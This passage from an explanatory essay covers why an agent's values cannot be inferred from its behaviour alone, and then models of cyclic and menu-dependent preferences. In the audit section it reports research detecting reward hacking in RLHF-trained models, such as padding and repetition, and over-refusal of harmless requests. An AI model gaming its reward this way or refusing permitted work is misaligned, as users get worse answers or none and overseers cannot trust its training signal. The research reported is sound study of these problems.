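Armstrong and Mindermann single out three *degenerate* pairs, which fit the policy perfectly but tell us nothing about the agent. For the assistant with the threshold, they are:

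| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| 0 for everything | Follows the threshold rule whatever the reward is |
| 1 for each choice the assistant actually makes, 0 for any other | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |
| −1 for each choice the assistant actually makes, 0 for any other | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward |

For every sensible pair of reward and planner, there is an opposite pair that produces the same behaviour, because reversing the sign of the reward and reversing the planner cancel out. If the assistant likes useful work and pursues it imperfectly, its behaviour equally fits an assistant that hates useful work and has a planner that works against its own goals, with the same imperfections.

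This ambiguity is worse than the usual kinds in IRL. Doubling every reward doesn't change what the agent prefers, so it doesn't matter that behaviour can't reveal the scale. If one environment reveals too little about an agent that plans perfectly, the analyst can watch it in others, but this may not help when the planner is unknown.

A system built to act on the agent's behalf can serve it very badly if it guesses the agent's values wrong. The system's *regret* is the amount by which it falls short of the best it could have done for the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem of Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the system does, its regret under some reward that fits the agent's behaviour is at least half the largest regret possible.

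### Why a preference for simplicity doesn't help

The degenerate pairs look contrived, and scientists usually prefer simpler explanations to contrived ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by its *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. The degenerate pairs have very low complexity by this measure.

Running the planner on the reward in any pair that fits the behaviour produces the policy, so a program for the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. A program for the policy needs only a few more lines to become a degenerate pair. The first pair needs a reward function that always returns 0. The second needs a reward function that checks whether an action matches the policy, and a loop that picks the action with the highest reward. A sensible pair can therefore be at most a few lines shorter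 than the degenerate ones. The mirror image of a sensible pair needs only a couple of extra minus signs.

A program for the assistant's rule needs an instruction such as "if the usefulness gap exceeds 1, compare usefulness, otherwise compare speed". If we interpret the assistant as valuing usefulness but missing small gaps, the program still needs that instruction. It must also state which part is the goal and which is the mistake, so this interpretation doesn't make the program shorter.

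Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that sensible pairs are considerably more complex than degenerate ones. One of their examples is anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences a judgment. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full description of a person's planner would have to include the size of every such effect, and the policy alone isn't enough to determine which effects are errors. The conjecture seems plausible, but the main result doesn't depend on it. Even if sensible pairs were as simple as degenerate ones, a preference for simplicity would not favor them.

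One could try to avoid this result in three ways, but each has a problem. The proof requires a reasonable programming language, and a language could instead be designed to give the sensible pair the shortest description, but its designer would already need to know the right pair. Penalising slow programs would count against the second pair, whose loop runs the policy once for every available action, but the zero-reward pair is as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but an analyst could still use the zero-reward pair in half of all situations and the second pair in the other half.

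### Normative assumptions

People constantly infer what others want, and their inferences often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what they call *normative assumptions*, which are claims about the reward or the planner that can't be learned by observing the agent. They compare the problem to David Hume's argument that facts about what is don't imply anything about what ought to be.

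One might assume that the assistant's choices are a better guide to its values when it has better information. Suppose we give it usefulness scores to two decimal places and it begins to respect gaps of 1 point. Under this assumption, its earlier threshold for ignoring such gaps was a flaw. But someone else could agree about everything the assistant did and still think that the extra decimals made it fixate on trivial differences.

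Asking people to supply the assumptions may not produce a single answer. The Allais paradox is a pair of choices between gambles in which many people violate the independence condition of expected utility theory. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about which choices were rational, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. So an inferred reward could depend on whom the analyst asked and which arguments those people had just heard.

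Most IRL methods avoid the theorem by assuming a planner from the start. The Boltzmann formula rules out planners that make worse actions more likely, and it rules out a zero reward for any agent that favours some actions over others. The formula is therefore a normative assumption too, though few of its users would call it that. Its usefulness depends on how inaccurate it can be before the inferred values are also wrong.

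### How wrong the assumed planner can be

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which errors the standard assumptions tolerate. They suppose that the agent has a true reward and uses one planner, while the analyst has unlimited data but assumes a different planner. The analyst infers a reward that would produce the observed behaviour under the assumed planner. By their stricter standard, the inference succeeds if this reward ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward.

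By that standard, the Boltzmann assumption tolerates only one error, a wrong temperature. In the full formula, a temperature parameter β multiplies every Q value, and a higher β makes the agent more consistent. A driver who takes three roads 67%, 24% and 9% of the time values them at 2, 1 and 0 if β is 1, and at 1, 0.5 and 0 if β is 2. An analyst who guesses β wrongly therefore gets only the scale of the values wrong.

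Their weaker standard requires only that the two rewards agree on which policies are best. Under this standard, the Boltzmann assumption works for any planner that takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. If the driver took the three roads 50%, 10% and 40% of the time, the analyst would wrongly conclude that the third road was better than the second, but would still identify the best one. Many systematic flaws violate even this condition. For example, if the assistant values usefulness, it makes the worse choice every time it compares debugging with translating. Assuming that the agent plans perfectly is riskier still, because that model allows for no errors.

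Neither standard can be met when the analyst assumes the wrong discount factor, except in trivial environments where actions don't affect what happens next. This is because some rewards don't affect behaviour. Suppose an agent receives 900 for entering a room and loses 1,000 one step later, when it leaves. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later loss counts as 900 on entry, so the room is neutral. An analyst who assumes 0.9 can't tell whether the true reward includes this gain and loss, and may infer a reward that does. If the agent's discount factor is really 0.91, the loss counts as 910, and the inferred reward makes the room 10 worse than neutral. Multiplying both amounts by a thousand would make it 10,000 worse.

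Wrong beliefs about the environment's dynamics (the probabilities that actions lead to particular new states) cause the same problem. A reward of 1,000 for heads and −1,000 for tails has an expected value of 0 if the coin is fair, but 20 if heads comes up 51% of the time.

A slightly wrong discount factor can make the inferred reward very wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, measured the distance between rewards on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies identically, to 1. They proved that any error in the discount factor or the dynamics, however small, makes it impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5, at which two rewards are almost unrelated.

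Small errors in the observed behaviour are just as dangerous in principle. An agent that very slightly prefers A behaves almost identically to one that very slightly prefers B, so a few unlucky samples could lead an analyst to the opposite ranking. Requiring all rewards to be equally large doesn't prevent this, because a large reward can consist mostly of amounts that are given at one step and taken back later.

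These theorems concern what an analyst can guarantee, and the bad cases involve rather strange rewards. Skalse and Abate note that an analyst could exclude such rewards from the start, but would then need to be sure that the true reward wasn't among them. In experiments, Lawrence Chan and colleagues found that wrong models of human planning can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that more accurate models reduce these errors. The theorems also assume that a reward function can express the agent's values, but some tasks can't be expressed by any reward function.

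The theorems about discounting are also hard to apply to language models. They cover agents with a constant discount factor, but GPT-4o's answers about delayed payments fitted a hyperbolic curve. Skalse and Abate leave open whether a similar result holds for hyperbolic discounting.

### Audits that assume the planner

The simplest way to avoid errors about discounting and dynamics is to treat each reply from a language model as a single action with no later steps. Bou and colleagues did this when they inferred a reward from pairs of replies by a detoxified model and its original version. They fixed the temperature in advance, so they had to infer only the reward, which they modelled as a weighted sum of features taken from the language model's representation of the text.

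The inferred reward ranked the detoxified model's reply above the original model's in 75% of pairs for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and in 77% for one with 8 billion. On a second task, in which the model was trained to be helpful, the figure was about 73% at both sizes.

Bou and colleagues also tried to narrow the range of rewards that could explain the data by splitting the pairs into five rounds and using the conclusions of each round as the starting point for the next. A logarithmic measure of the remaining spread was −196 when they inferred the reward all at once and −897 with five rounds, although accuracy was about the same (76% and 75%). The extra rounds did improve retraining. A model trained on the first round's reward avoided toxic language by producing fragments such as "Edit. And", while models trained on the later rewards wrote fluently.

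This reduced the ambiguity about the reward for an assumed planner, but not the ambiguity about the planner. If a model's planner worked against its reward, the same procedure would infer the opposite of the true reward with just as much confidence.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, had a better reason for the planner they assumed. They studied models trained by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which a reward model learned from human judgments scores the replies, and a penalty keeps the trained model close to the original. If this training works perfectly, the probability of a reply afterwards is proportional to

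(its probability before training) × e^(R/k)

where R is the reply's reward and k is the strength of the penalty. If two replies to a prompt were equally likely before training and one is four times as likely afterwards, its reward must be higher by k ln 4, or about 1.39k.

Beigi and colleagues trained a network to score replies so that it could pick out the trained model's reply from a group that also contained four by the original model. They tested the method on Llama-2-7B with five known reward models. The inferred and true rewards had a rank correlation of 0.81 to 0.89 and agreed on 84 to 88% of pairs. When the researchers retrained the original model on the inferred reward, GPT-4 preferred its replies to the real trained model's 46 to 49% of the time, where 50% would mean no overall preference.

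They then looked for *reward hacking*, in which a model earns reward through shortcuts that don't improve its replies. They broke the inferred reward into simpler features and searched for those that were unusually strong in replies that people had labelled as hacked. In models that wrote too much, for example, they found 22 such features, including needless elaboration and repetition. Given one hacked reply and one normal one, a score based on these features ranked the hacked reply higher 86 to 91% of the time. Penalising the features in further training cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2% and slightly increased refusals of harmful ones.

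The method needs roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of each kind of hacking, and those labels are normative assumptions. A model that pads its answers might value length, or it might value quality and mistake length for quality. Labelling the padding as a fault assumes the second explanation.

Both audits compare a model with an earlier version of it, so they recover only what training changed. They treat whatever the original model already favoured as part of the planner. Someone auditing another company's model might also not know which kind of training it had, and then couldn't justify using the formula.

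### Inferring preferences and flaws together

In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) tried to infer models' preferences and their decision-making flaws together. They had Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B play three two-player games for one to five rounds, and told each model the fixed rule its partner followed. In a public goods game, contributing tokens costs the player but raises the two players' combined earnings. In a collective-risk game, both players may lose tokens if they contribute too little in total. In a common-pool game, they draw on a shared resource that collapses if they take too much.

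The value of an outcome is, up to a constant scale,

U = θ_m[(1 − θ_a)X + θ_a Y] − θ_eq|X − Y| + θ_env E

where X is the model's own earnings, Y its partner's, and E the effect on the environment. The weights θ_m, θ_eq and θ_env say how much the model cares about money, equality and the environment, and θ_a is the share of its concern for money that goes to its partner. A purely selfish player has θ_m = 1 and θ_a = 0.

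The planner's five adjustable parts are the temperature parameter, a discount factor, a chance of looking only one step ahead, a tendency to repeat the last action, and a chance of choosing completely at random. A stingy contribution might therefore come from selfishness or from a planner that overlooks later rounds. To help separate these explanations, Abels and colleagues used 500 scenarios per game, in which different motives favoured different actions, and repeated 100 of them ten times to measure randomness.

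The researchers had no access to the models' true values, so they gave the models instructions describing 24 sets of priorities in words. The correlation between the intended and inferred weights was 0.92 in the collective-risk game, 0.89 in the public goods game and 0.87 in the common-pool game. The method distinguished extreme weights well but intermediate ones poorly. For example, intended weights on money of 1/3 and 1/2 produced average estimates of 0.471 and 0.484.

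Some of the mismatches were large. When the models were instructed to care only about the environment, the inferred weight on it was 0.99 in the collective-risk game but 0.42 in the common-pool game. The models may have followed the instruction less faithfully in the common-pool game. Or they may have tried to protect the resource but planned badly in a way that the five parts of the planner don't capture, which would have distorted the estimate of their values.

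The predictions give some support to the view that both parts are necessary. On scenarios held back from the fitting, the full model predicted choices better than a model that took the instructed values as given and fitted only the planner, and better than one that assumed near-perfect planning and fitted only the values. But better predictions can't show that the full model separates values from planning correctly, since a different split could produce the same choices.

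Consistency across games is stronger evidence. The weights inferred from one game generally matched those from another about as well as the instructions matched them. A degenerate reward that only listed the choices in one game would imply nothing about the next. But when Abels and colleagues used one game to predict choices in another, they carried over the planner along with the values, so that test doesn't isolate the values.

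Their method still needs normative assumptions. The temperature parameter can't be negative, which excludes the mirror image. The starting probabilities also favour a planner that looks ahead and rarely errs, so the method infers a flaw only when the choices provide evidence of one. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that the split between preferences and decision-making is unique.

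Their planner also couldn't explain the assistant's cycle. In a single choice with no later rounds, only the temperature and the chance of a random pick matter, and neither makes a worse option more likely than a better one. So the method would treat the assistant as indifferent, just as the Bradley–Terry model does. It covers more kinds of flaws than random error, but someone still had to specify them.

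### What access to an AI's internals adds

Armstrong and Mindermann had humans in mind. An AI developer, unlike a psychologist, can put the same system in the same situation a thousand times, then change one detail and repeat the test. This makes it much easier to learn what the system does and to separate random variation from regular patterns, but it doesn't get around the theorem, which already assumes that the analyst knows the policy perfectly.

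The theorem considers only behaviour, so it does not apply to inferences that also use the system's weights. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who calls Bob's bet in a poker game. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. If we could read her decision procedure and found that it estimated her chances from the cards and called when she was likely to win, we would conclude that she wanted the money.

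That works only if the part labelled as an estimate of her chances really is one. The parts of a neural network aren't labelled, and a probe that predicts the network's choices doesn't show what each part represents.

Training records also help. If every reward in training went to the more useful job, the assistant's threshold looks like an error that training failed to remove. If the human raters ignored small differences, the assistant probably learned the threshold from them. But the records show only what the developers rewarded, and a system can learn to pursue something else that happened to earn the same reward, as in reward hacking.

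Developers can also change the planner, for instance by giving the model more time to reason, and see how its choices change. GPT-4o's exchange rates shifted when it had more time to reason. Treating the answers it gave after more reasoning as closer to its real values assumes that reasoning corrects the planner without changing the values. That is a reasonable guess, but it is the same sort of assumption as before, and people's intuitions about it come from experience with other people.

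Access to an AI's internals weakens the impossibility result because normative assumptions can then refer to mechanisms as well as choices. How much it helps depends on what the developer finds. Suppose she traces the assistant's threshold to an estimate of how unreliable the usefulness scores are, and the threshold shrinks when the scores become more reliable. She then has good reason to call the threshold a workaround for poor information and to say that the assistant values usefulness. But if she finds only a fixed number, with no estimate behind it and no more precise goal that it approximates, she could call the threshold a flaw only by attributing to the assistant a goal that she hadn't found inside it.

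## The view that cycles and context effects belong in the model

An analyst who finds no goal behind the assistant's threshold can stop treating the threshold as an error and describe the choices as they are. On this view, a cycle is a fact about what the agent prefers, so a model of its preferences should reproduce it. The model should also reproduce choices that change with the *menu*, the set of options on offer.

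This view requires replacing the single ranking, and researchers have tried using several rankings at once, scores for pairs of options, and utilities that depend on which other options are available. They developed most of these models for human choices, often the judgments used to train language models, but the formulas apply to any observed agent.

### Several rankings in one agent

Suppose an AI assistant ranks three jobs, debugging (A), translating (B) and trip planning (C), in the order ABC by speed, BCA by usefulness and CAB by cost. Each time it chooses between two jobs, it uses one of these criteria, picked at random. Debugging ranks above translating in two of the three orders, so the assistant picks debugging over translating two-thirds of the time. Likewise, it picks translating over trip planning, and trip planning over debugging, two-thirds of the time. Its majority choices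 form a cycle, even though it follows a transitive ranking each time it chooses.

Voting theorists call this a *Condorcet cycle*. If the assistant uses only these three orders, a cycle appears whenever each has a share below half. If it may also use the other three possible orders, about 6% of all the ways to divide the shares produce a cycle, according to simulations in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*. Cycles are much more likely with more options. When three or more judges each rank n replies at random, the chance that their majority votes contain no cycle shrinks exponentially as n grows. The same paper proves that, if there are no ties, every longer cycle contains three options that form a cycle, so an auditor can find out whether any cycles exist by checking only triples.

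A mixture of rankings can't explain every cycle. Any one ranking agrees with at most two of the three steps "A over B, B over C, C over A", so under a mixture their probabilities add up to at most 2. If the assistant takes each step 80% of the time, they add up to 2.4, which no mixture can produce. A mixture also can't produce the threshold rule's cycle, which repeats every time. This limit is a strength of the mixture model, because it allows data to refute the model.

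Even when a mixture of rankings fits, pairwise choices often can't show which rankings are in it. An assistant that follows the ranking ABC half the time and CBA the other half will split 50–50 on every pair. So will one that alternates between BAC and CAB, or one that flips a coin. Yet the first assistant puts debugging (A) at the top half the time, and the second never does.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that the share of rankings that put an option first can't exceed that option's worst result against any single rival, since every ranking with debugging at the top favours debugging in all its comparisons. This bound shows how much the pairs reveal. In the 50–50 case it is one half for each job, which leaves many possibilities open. In the two-thirds cycle it is one third for each job, and because the three bounds add up to exactly 1, each job must come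 first exactly a third of the time. Only one mixture fits this cycle. A ranking can agree with at most two of the three steps, so the steps' probabilities can add up to at most 2. They add up to exactly 2 here, so every ranking in the mixture must agree with two of the steps, and only ABC, BCA and CAB do.

Assumptions about the rankings can make up for missing data. In *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved that when an agent switches between two Bradley–Terry models, each with its own scores, the parameters are identifiable except in a vanishing fraction of cases. Pairwise data must cover at least five options for this to work, because four options give only six pairs for seven unknowns (three free scores for each model, plus the share of choices made with one of them). Five options give ten pairs for nine unknowns.

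Without such an assumption, pairwise comparisons aren't enough. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) reports a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise data can't identify the different types of annotator behind a set of judgments, and that identifying them requires rankings of three or more replies.

Asking a language model to put all three jobs in order forces a transitive answer, so even an agent with no rankings would appear to have some. A fairer test is to collect rankings repeatedly and check whether the proportions of each match how often the model picks one job over another in separate pairwise choices. Most work on mixtures concerns groups of people, but *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) applies the idea to the choices of individual language models.

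### Scores for pairs of options

An 80% cycle needs a model without rankings. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, proposed one, the General Preference Model, which gives each option a list of numbers (a vector) instead of a single score. In the simplest version each option is a point (x, y) on a plane, and

s(A over B) = x_A y_B − y_A x_B

The Bradley–Terry model's logistic function then turns s into a probability, so s is the logarithm of the odds, or *log-odds*, that the agent picks A. Swapping A and B reverses the sign of s, so the probabilities of picking A and picking B add up to 1.

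Geometrically, the score is the product of A's and B's distances from the centre, multiplied by the sine of the anticlockwise angle from A to B. The sine is positive for angles between zero and half a turn, so each option beats every option less than half a turn anticlockwise from it.

To reproduce the 80% cycle, we put debugging at 0°, translating at 120° and trip planning at 240°, all at a distance of 1.265 from the centre. The sine of 120° is 0.866, and 1.265² is 1.6, so the score for debugging over translating is 1.6 × 0.866 = 1.386, which gives a probability of 80%. The angles from translating to trip planning and from trip planning to debugging are also 120°, so those comparisons give 80% too. The Bradley–Terry model had to predict 50% for all three.

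The Bradley–Terry model is the special case of this model in which every option has y = 1. The formula then becomes s = x_A − x_B, the difference between two scores. More complicated patterns need more planes, and the scores from each are added together. Zhang and colleagues prove that with as many planes as options, the model can represent any table of pairwise preferences.

A language model computes each reply's vector separately, so comparing 100 replies takes 100 runs of the model. Earlier models that could represent cycles processed two replies at a time, so they needed one run for each of the 4,950 pairs, and their result could depend on which reply came first.

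Zhang and colleagues built four datasets of preferences that ran in cycles, for example from honest replies to truthful ones to helpful ones and back. Their model predicted 100% of the choices, while a Bradley–Terry model predicted between 50% and 63%. No ranking could have scored above 67%. The test pairs were not used in training but came from the same dataset as the training pairs, so the result shows that the model can represent cycles, but not that real preferences contain them.

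On RewardBench, a standard test of whether a model can pick the better of two replies, using vectors instead of Bradley–Terry scores raised average accuracy from 74.9% to 82.3% for a model with 2 billion parameters and from 90.6% to 91.9% for one with 8 billion. At 8 billion, the Bradley–Terry model was still slightly better on reasoning. RewardBench pairs one good reply with one bad reply for each prompt, so it has no cycles to predict, and the gain probably came from the vectors' extra flexibility.

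The chatbot that the researchers trained on the new model's judgments generally beat GPT-4 Turbo more often than one trained on Bradley–Terry scores did, but it also wrote longer replies. In one comparison, it won 45.6% of the time and the Bradley–Terry chatbot won 42.1%. Correcting for length reversed their order, with win rates of 36.1% and 40.0%.

### Separating the ranking from the cycle

Suppose a fourth job arrives, fixing a security hole, and the assistant prefers it to the other three. The one-plane model can't represent this preference, because the other three points would all have to lie within the half-turn after the new job's point, and they are spread around the whole circle. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that two planes are enough to fit a dominant option alongside some cycles. But for any number of planes, there is some cycle that the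 model can't fit together with a dominant option.

Their solution is to add an ordinary score r for each option:

s(A over B) = (r_A − r_B) + (x_A y_B − y_A x_B)

The security job can now have a high r, while the other three keep their places on the circle.

This formula relies on a theorem by David Balduzzi and colleagues. Any table of log-odds splits in exactly one way into a transitive part, made of differences between ratings, and a cyclic part, in which each option's scores average zero. An option's rating is its average log-odds against every option in the set, including itself, where the log-odds are 0.

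Suppose the assistant picks debugging over translating 80% of the time and translating over trip planning 80% of the time, but splits 50–50 between debugging and trip planning. Debugging's rating is (0 + 1.386 + 0) / 3 = 0.462. Translating's rating is 0, and trip planning's is −0.462.

| Comparison | Observed choices | Log-odds | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 80% | 1.386 | 0.462 | 0.924 |
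| B over C | 80% | 1.386 | 0.462 | 0.924 |
| A over C | 50% | 0 | 0.924 | −0.924 |

According to this analysis, the even split between debugging and trip planning comes from a ranking that favours debugging and a cycle that favours trip planning by the same amount, rather than from indifference. But the ratings are averages over the options in the set, so adding a fourth job could change how the analysis divides preferences among the original three into a ranking and a cycle.

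Huang and colleagues tested their model on artificial data with four replies to each prompt, three in a cycle and one that beat them all. The models first learned which reply was dominant, which raised accuracy from 50% to 75%, and then learned the cycle, which raised it towards 100%. Their model finished the first stage faster than a General Preference Model with two planes and ended up more accurate. With only one plane, the General Preference Model never learned the cycle.

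The gains on human preferences were small. On RewardBench 2, a model must pick the best of four replies. With the small language model, the best previous model scored 56.4% and the new one 57.6%. With the larger language model, the scores were 70.1% and 71.0%, and plain Bradley–Terry was still best at mathematics. Removing individual design features, such as the requirement that all vectors have the same length, changed the average by between −1.14 and +0.58 points. A gain of about one point is no larger than the effect of ordinary design choices, so it is weak evidence that the preferences contain cycles.

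The cyclic part of the trained model is also not a reliable measure of how cyclic the preferences are. The theory requires the vectors to average zero, but in one trained model, whose vectors all had length 1, they averaged about (0.13, −0.51). Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the supposedly cyclic part may therefore include some of the ranking.

### Utilities that change with the menu

Even a perfect model of pairwise choices can't predict what happens when a third option appears. Suppose the assistant chooses debugging and translating equally often. Someone then adds a third option, debugging the same program with a slower tool. The assistant almost never chooses it because it is worse than ordinary debugging, but when it is available, the assistant chooses ordinary debugging 73% of the time. Marketing researchers call this the *decoy effect* and have often found it in shoppers.

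Neither a random utility model nor a mixture of rankings can produce this result. In both, debugging is chosen only when it ranks above every other option on the menu. Adding an option can make this less frequent but not more, so debugging's share of choices could never rise above 50%.

Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, let each option on the menu add to or subtract from the utility of every other:

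u(A on the menu) = v_A + the effect on A of each other option on the menu

P(A from the menu) = e^u(A) / (the sum of e^u over the whole menu)

Let debugging and translating both have v = 0 and no effect on each other, which gives the 50–50 split. Let the slow tool have v = −5, and let its presence add 1 to debugging's v and nothing to translating's. Then e^1 = 2.718, e^0 = 1 and e^−5 = 0.007, so debugging gets 2.718 / 3.725 = 73%, translating gets 27%, and the slow tool gets 0.2%.

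Other effects fit the same scheme. In the *similarity effect*, two options that resemble each other reduce each other's appeal, so the added term is negative. In the *compromise effect*, an option gains appeal when it lies between two extremes. The model needs a term for the pair of extremes, because neither produces the effect alone. Norms can also make choices depend on the menu, as when a polite guest leaves the last slice of cake.

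In *DeepHalo*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a neural network that includes such terms. Each layer combines an option's features with a summary of the whole menu. Developers can limit the network to effects of single options, or allow effects of pairs, triples and so on. Unlike Seshadri and colleagues' model, it can use features such as price to predict choices involving options that weren't in its training data.

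One test of DeepHalo used invented data about drinks. When only Coke and 7-Up are available, each gets half the market. When Pepsi is added, it takes 49%, 7-Up keeps 50%, and Coke falls to 1%. DeepHalo correctly found that Pepsi's presence lowers Coke's utility relative to 7-Up's. In the rule behind the data, shoppers first choose between cola and non-cola, and those who want a cola nearly always take Pepsi over Coke. The network recovered the rule's effect on market shares, but an analyst would have to guess the rule itself.

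Choices can identify only relative effects in such models. The choices in the decoy example would be the same if the slow tool made translating and itself each less attractive by 1, instead of making debugging more attractive by 1. Seshadri and colleagues also prove that choices from menus of a single size can never identify the effects. If an agent picks A, B and C from a menu of three with probabilities 80%, 10% and 10%, every possible set of pairwise choices is compatible with that. Observing choices from all menus of two different sizes is enough, unless those menus are just the pairs and the full set. This is a practical problem for AI systems because most audits use only pairs. The 500 outcomes in *Utility Engineering* could have strong context effects on one another that its forced choices would never reveal.

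### Acting on preferences with no best option

A developer who wants a system to act on someone's preferences normally trains it to pick the option with the highest utility. When those preferences form a cycle, there may be no such option. If the system always picks debugging, the person would rather have had trip planning, and for any other fixed choice there is also something they would have preferred.

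*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats the problem as a game in which two players each choose a policy, which now means a probability for each possible reply. Each player draws a reply from its policy, and the reply the judge prefers wins. The goal is a policy that wins at least half the time, on average, against every other policy. The minimax theorem from game theory guarantees that such a policy exists. When both players use it, neither can gain by switching, so it is a *Nash equilibrium*.

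For the 80% cycle, the solution is to pick each job a third of the time. Any fixed choice wins (50% + 80% + 20%) / 3 = 50% of the time against this policy, so no policy beats it more than half the time.

The solution can be less obvious when a cycle is uneven. Suppose a person prefers A to B 80% of the time, B to C 60% and C to A 70%. In a three-way cycle, the policy picks each option in proportion to how far the contest between the other two is from 50–50. That distance is 10 points for A, 20 for B and 30 for C, so the policy picks A one-sixth of the time, B one-third and C half. A and C have the same average win rate, but the policy picks C three times as often because C beats A directly.

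The policy doesn't always randomise. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility* gives an example in which three replies form a cycle and a fourth narrowly beats each of them, by 51% to 53%, so the policy gives the fourth reply every time. The paper proves that, if there are no ties, the policy always gives the same reply if and only if that reply beats every other by majority vote. Such a winner is unlikely when judges' rankings are random and there are many replies. With three judges and n replies, its probability falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Real replies often differ in quality in ways that most judges recognise, so winners are probably more common in practice.

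Training a system to find this policy can be difficult. In simple *self-play*, the system competes against its own latest version. If it currently favours debugging, it learns to favour trip planning, then translating, then debugging again. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) finds that simple self-play can be unstable and stabilises it by limiting how far the policy moves at each step. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes that the usual penalty for straying from the original model also gives the game a unique equilibrium.

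Huang and colleagues instead changed the game during training. Their system follows only the transitive part of the preferences in the first round, then gives the cyclic part more weight in later rounds. With the small preference model, this raised the length-corrected win rate on one benchmark from 43.0% to 44.8%. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) extends Nash learning to diffusion models, which generate images.

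Nash learning randomises over a cycle, but it doesn't generally represent views in proportion to their support. If 51% of people prefer one reply and 49% another, it gives the first reply every time. Kim and colleagues point out that ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback does the same if it has no penalty for straying from the original model. They propose choosing each option with a probability proportional to its worst result against any rival, which gives a 51–49 split here and equal shares in the 80% cycle. This proportionality lowers average satisfaction considerably. On film rankings from 1,297 people, their policy's choices beat randomly chosen films 59.9% of the time, compared with 77.1% for Nash learning.

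All these policies are recommendations for someone acting on an agent's behalf. They don't predict what the agent would choose if it saw all three options together.

### Can these models fit anything?

A critic can say that a model flexible enough to include every inconsistency doesn't explain behaviour, because it would fit any behaviour at all. One way to check this is to count each model's free parameters.

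| Model | Numbers to estimate for n options | For 10 options |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | n − 1 | 9 |
| Mixture of two Bradley–Terry models | 2n − 1 | 19 |
| General Preference Model, one plane | at most 2n | 20 |
| Separate probability for every pair | n(n − 1)/2 | 45 |
| Menu effects of single options | n(n − 1) − 1 | 89 |
| Separate probabilities for every menu | (n − 2)2^(n−1) + 1 | 4,097 |

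The objection is right about the models with separate probabilities for every pair or every menu. They have one parameter for each observable quantity, so they would fit any data perfectly and predict nothing new. Seshadri and colleagues' model also fits any set of pairwise choices, and makes testable predictions only when menus vary in size. The mixture and the one-plane model are much more restricted. For 500 outcomes, the one-plane model has at most 1,000 parameters to fit 124,750 pairs.

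Testing a model on new choices can show whether its extra parameters describe something real, which counting them can't. If they only fit noise, the model should predict those choices worse than a simpler one does. Seshadri and colleagues tested this on about 8,200 real choices of how to travel to work or to the shops around San Francisco. Their model predicted held-out choices better than both the conditional logit, which has no menu effects, and mixtures of conditional logits. It did best when they restricted it further by giving each option two short vectors, one for how other options affect it and one for how it affects them.

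That restriction matters most when data are scarce. In another of their datasets, people saw three nature photographs and picked the odd one out. Menu effects are unavoidable here, because a beach is the odd one out when the other two photographs show mountains, but not when one of them shows another beach. With 120 photographs, the unrestricted model has 14,279 parameters, estimated from 3,355 choices. It still did better than the models without menu effects, but clearly worse than the restricted versions.

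Zhang, Wang and colleagues' results for DeepHalo suggest that simple menu effects account for most of the improvement in prediction. On held-out trips to work, the conditional logit gave the traveller's actual choice a geometric mean probability of 38.7%. Adding the menu effects of single options raised this to 44.2%, and DeepHalo reached 44.6%. On a larger set of hotel bookings with up to 38 hotels per search, a flexible neural network without menu effects reached 7.6% and DeepHalo 8.0%. These improvements are consistent but often small. They were also measured on people's choices, and an AI system may respond to menus quite differently.

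Better prediction is evidence against overfitting, but the critic also complains that these models reveal little about what the agent values. This complaint applies least to the mixture, since each of its rankings is an ordinary set of preferences, and one might correspond to speed and another to cost. Positions on a circle can't be interpreted this way. They show that trip planning beats debugging but not what is good about either, much as Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate reward functions simply reward the agent for whatever it does.

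A single plane can match the threshold assistant's cycle as closely as we like if the points are far enough from the centre, but it leaves out the rule that produces the cycle. Suppose a new job is added with a usefulness of 5 and a speed of 1. The threshold rule predicts that the assistant will choose it over each of the other three, because it is more than 1 point more useful than any of them. The three fitted points predict nothing about the new job until someone has observed choices that involve it. A network that computed each point from the job's description might predict correctly, but only if it had learned something equivalent to the rule, which needs just one number besides the scores.

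## The view that duties and rights can be rewritten as preferences over outcomes

The assistant's threshold is a rule for comparing jobs. Other rules are constraints, such as one against opening a patient's private record without her permission. A constraint can rule out the act with the better outcome. Some philosophers still represent constraints as preferences over outcomes, by counting whether someone broke the rule as part of the outcome. An agent that keeps the rule is then choosing the outcome it ranks higher. They call this move *consequentialising*. An analyst who accepts it can keep using utility functions and only has to describe outcomes in more detail.

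### Putting the duty into the outcome

The clinic's assistant asks the nurse instead of opening the record. If we describe only the results, the outcomes are "right appointment now" and "right appointment in an hour", and the assistant seems to prefer delay. If we also describe how each result came about, the outcomes become "right appointment now, record opened without permission" and "right appointment in an hour, record unopened", and it isn't odd to prefer the second.

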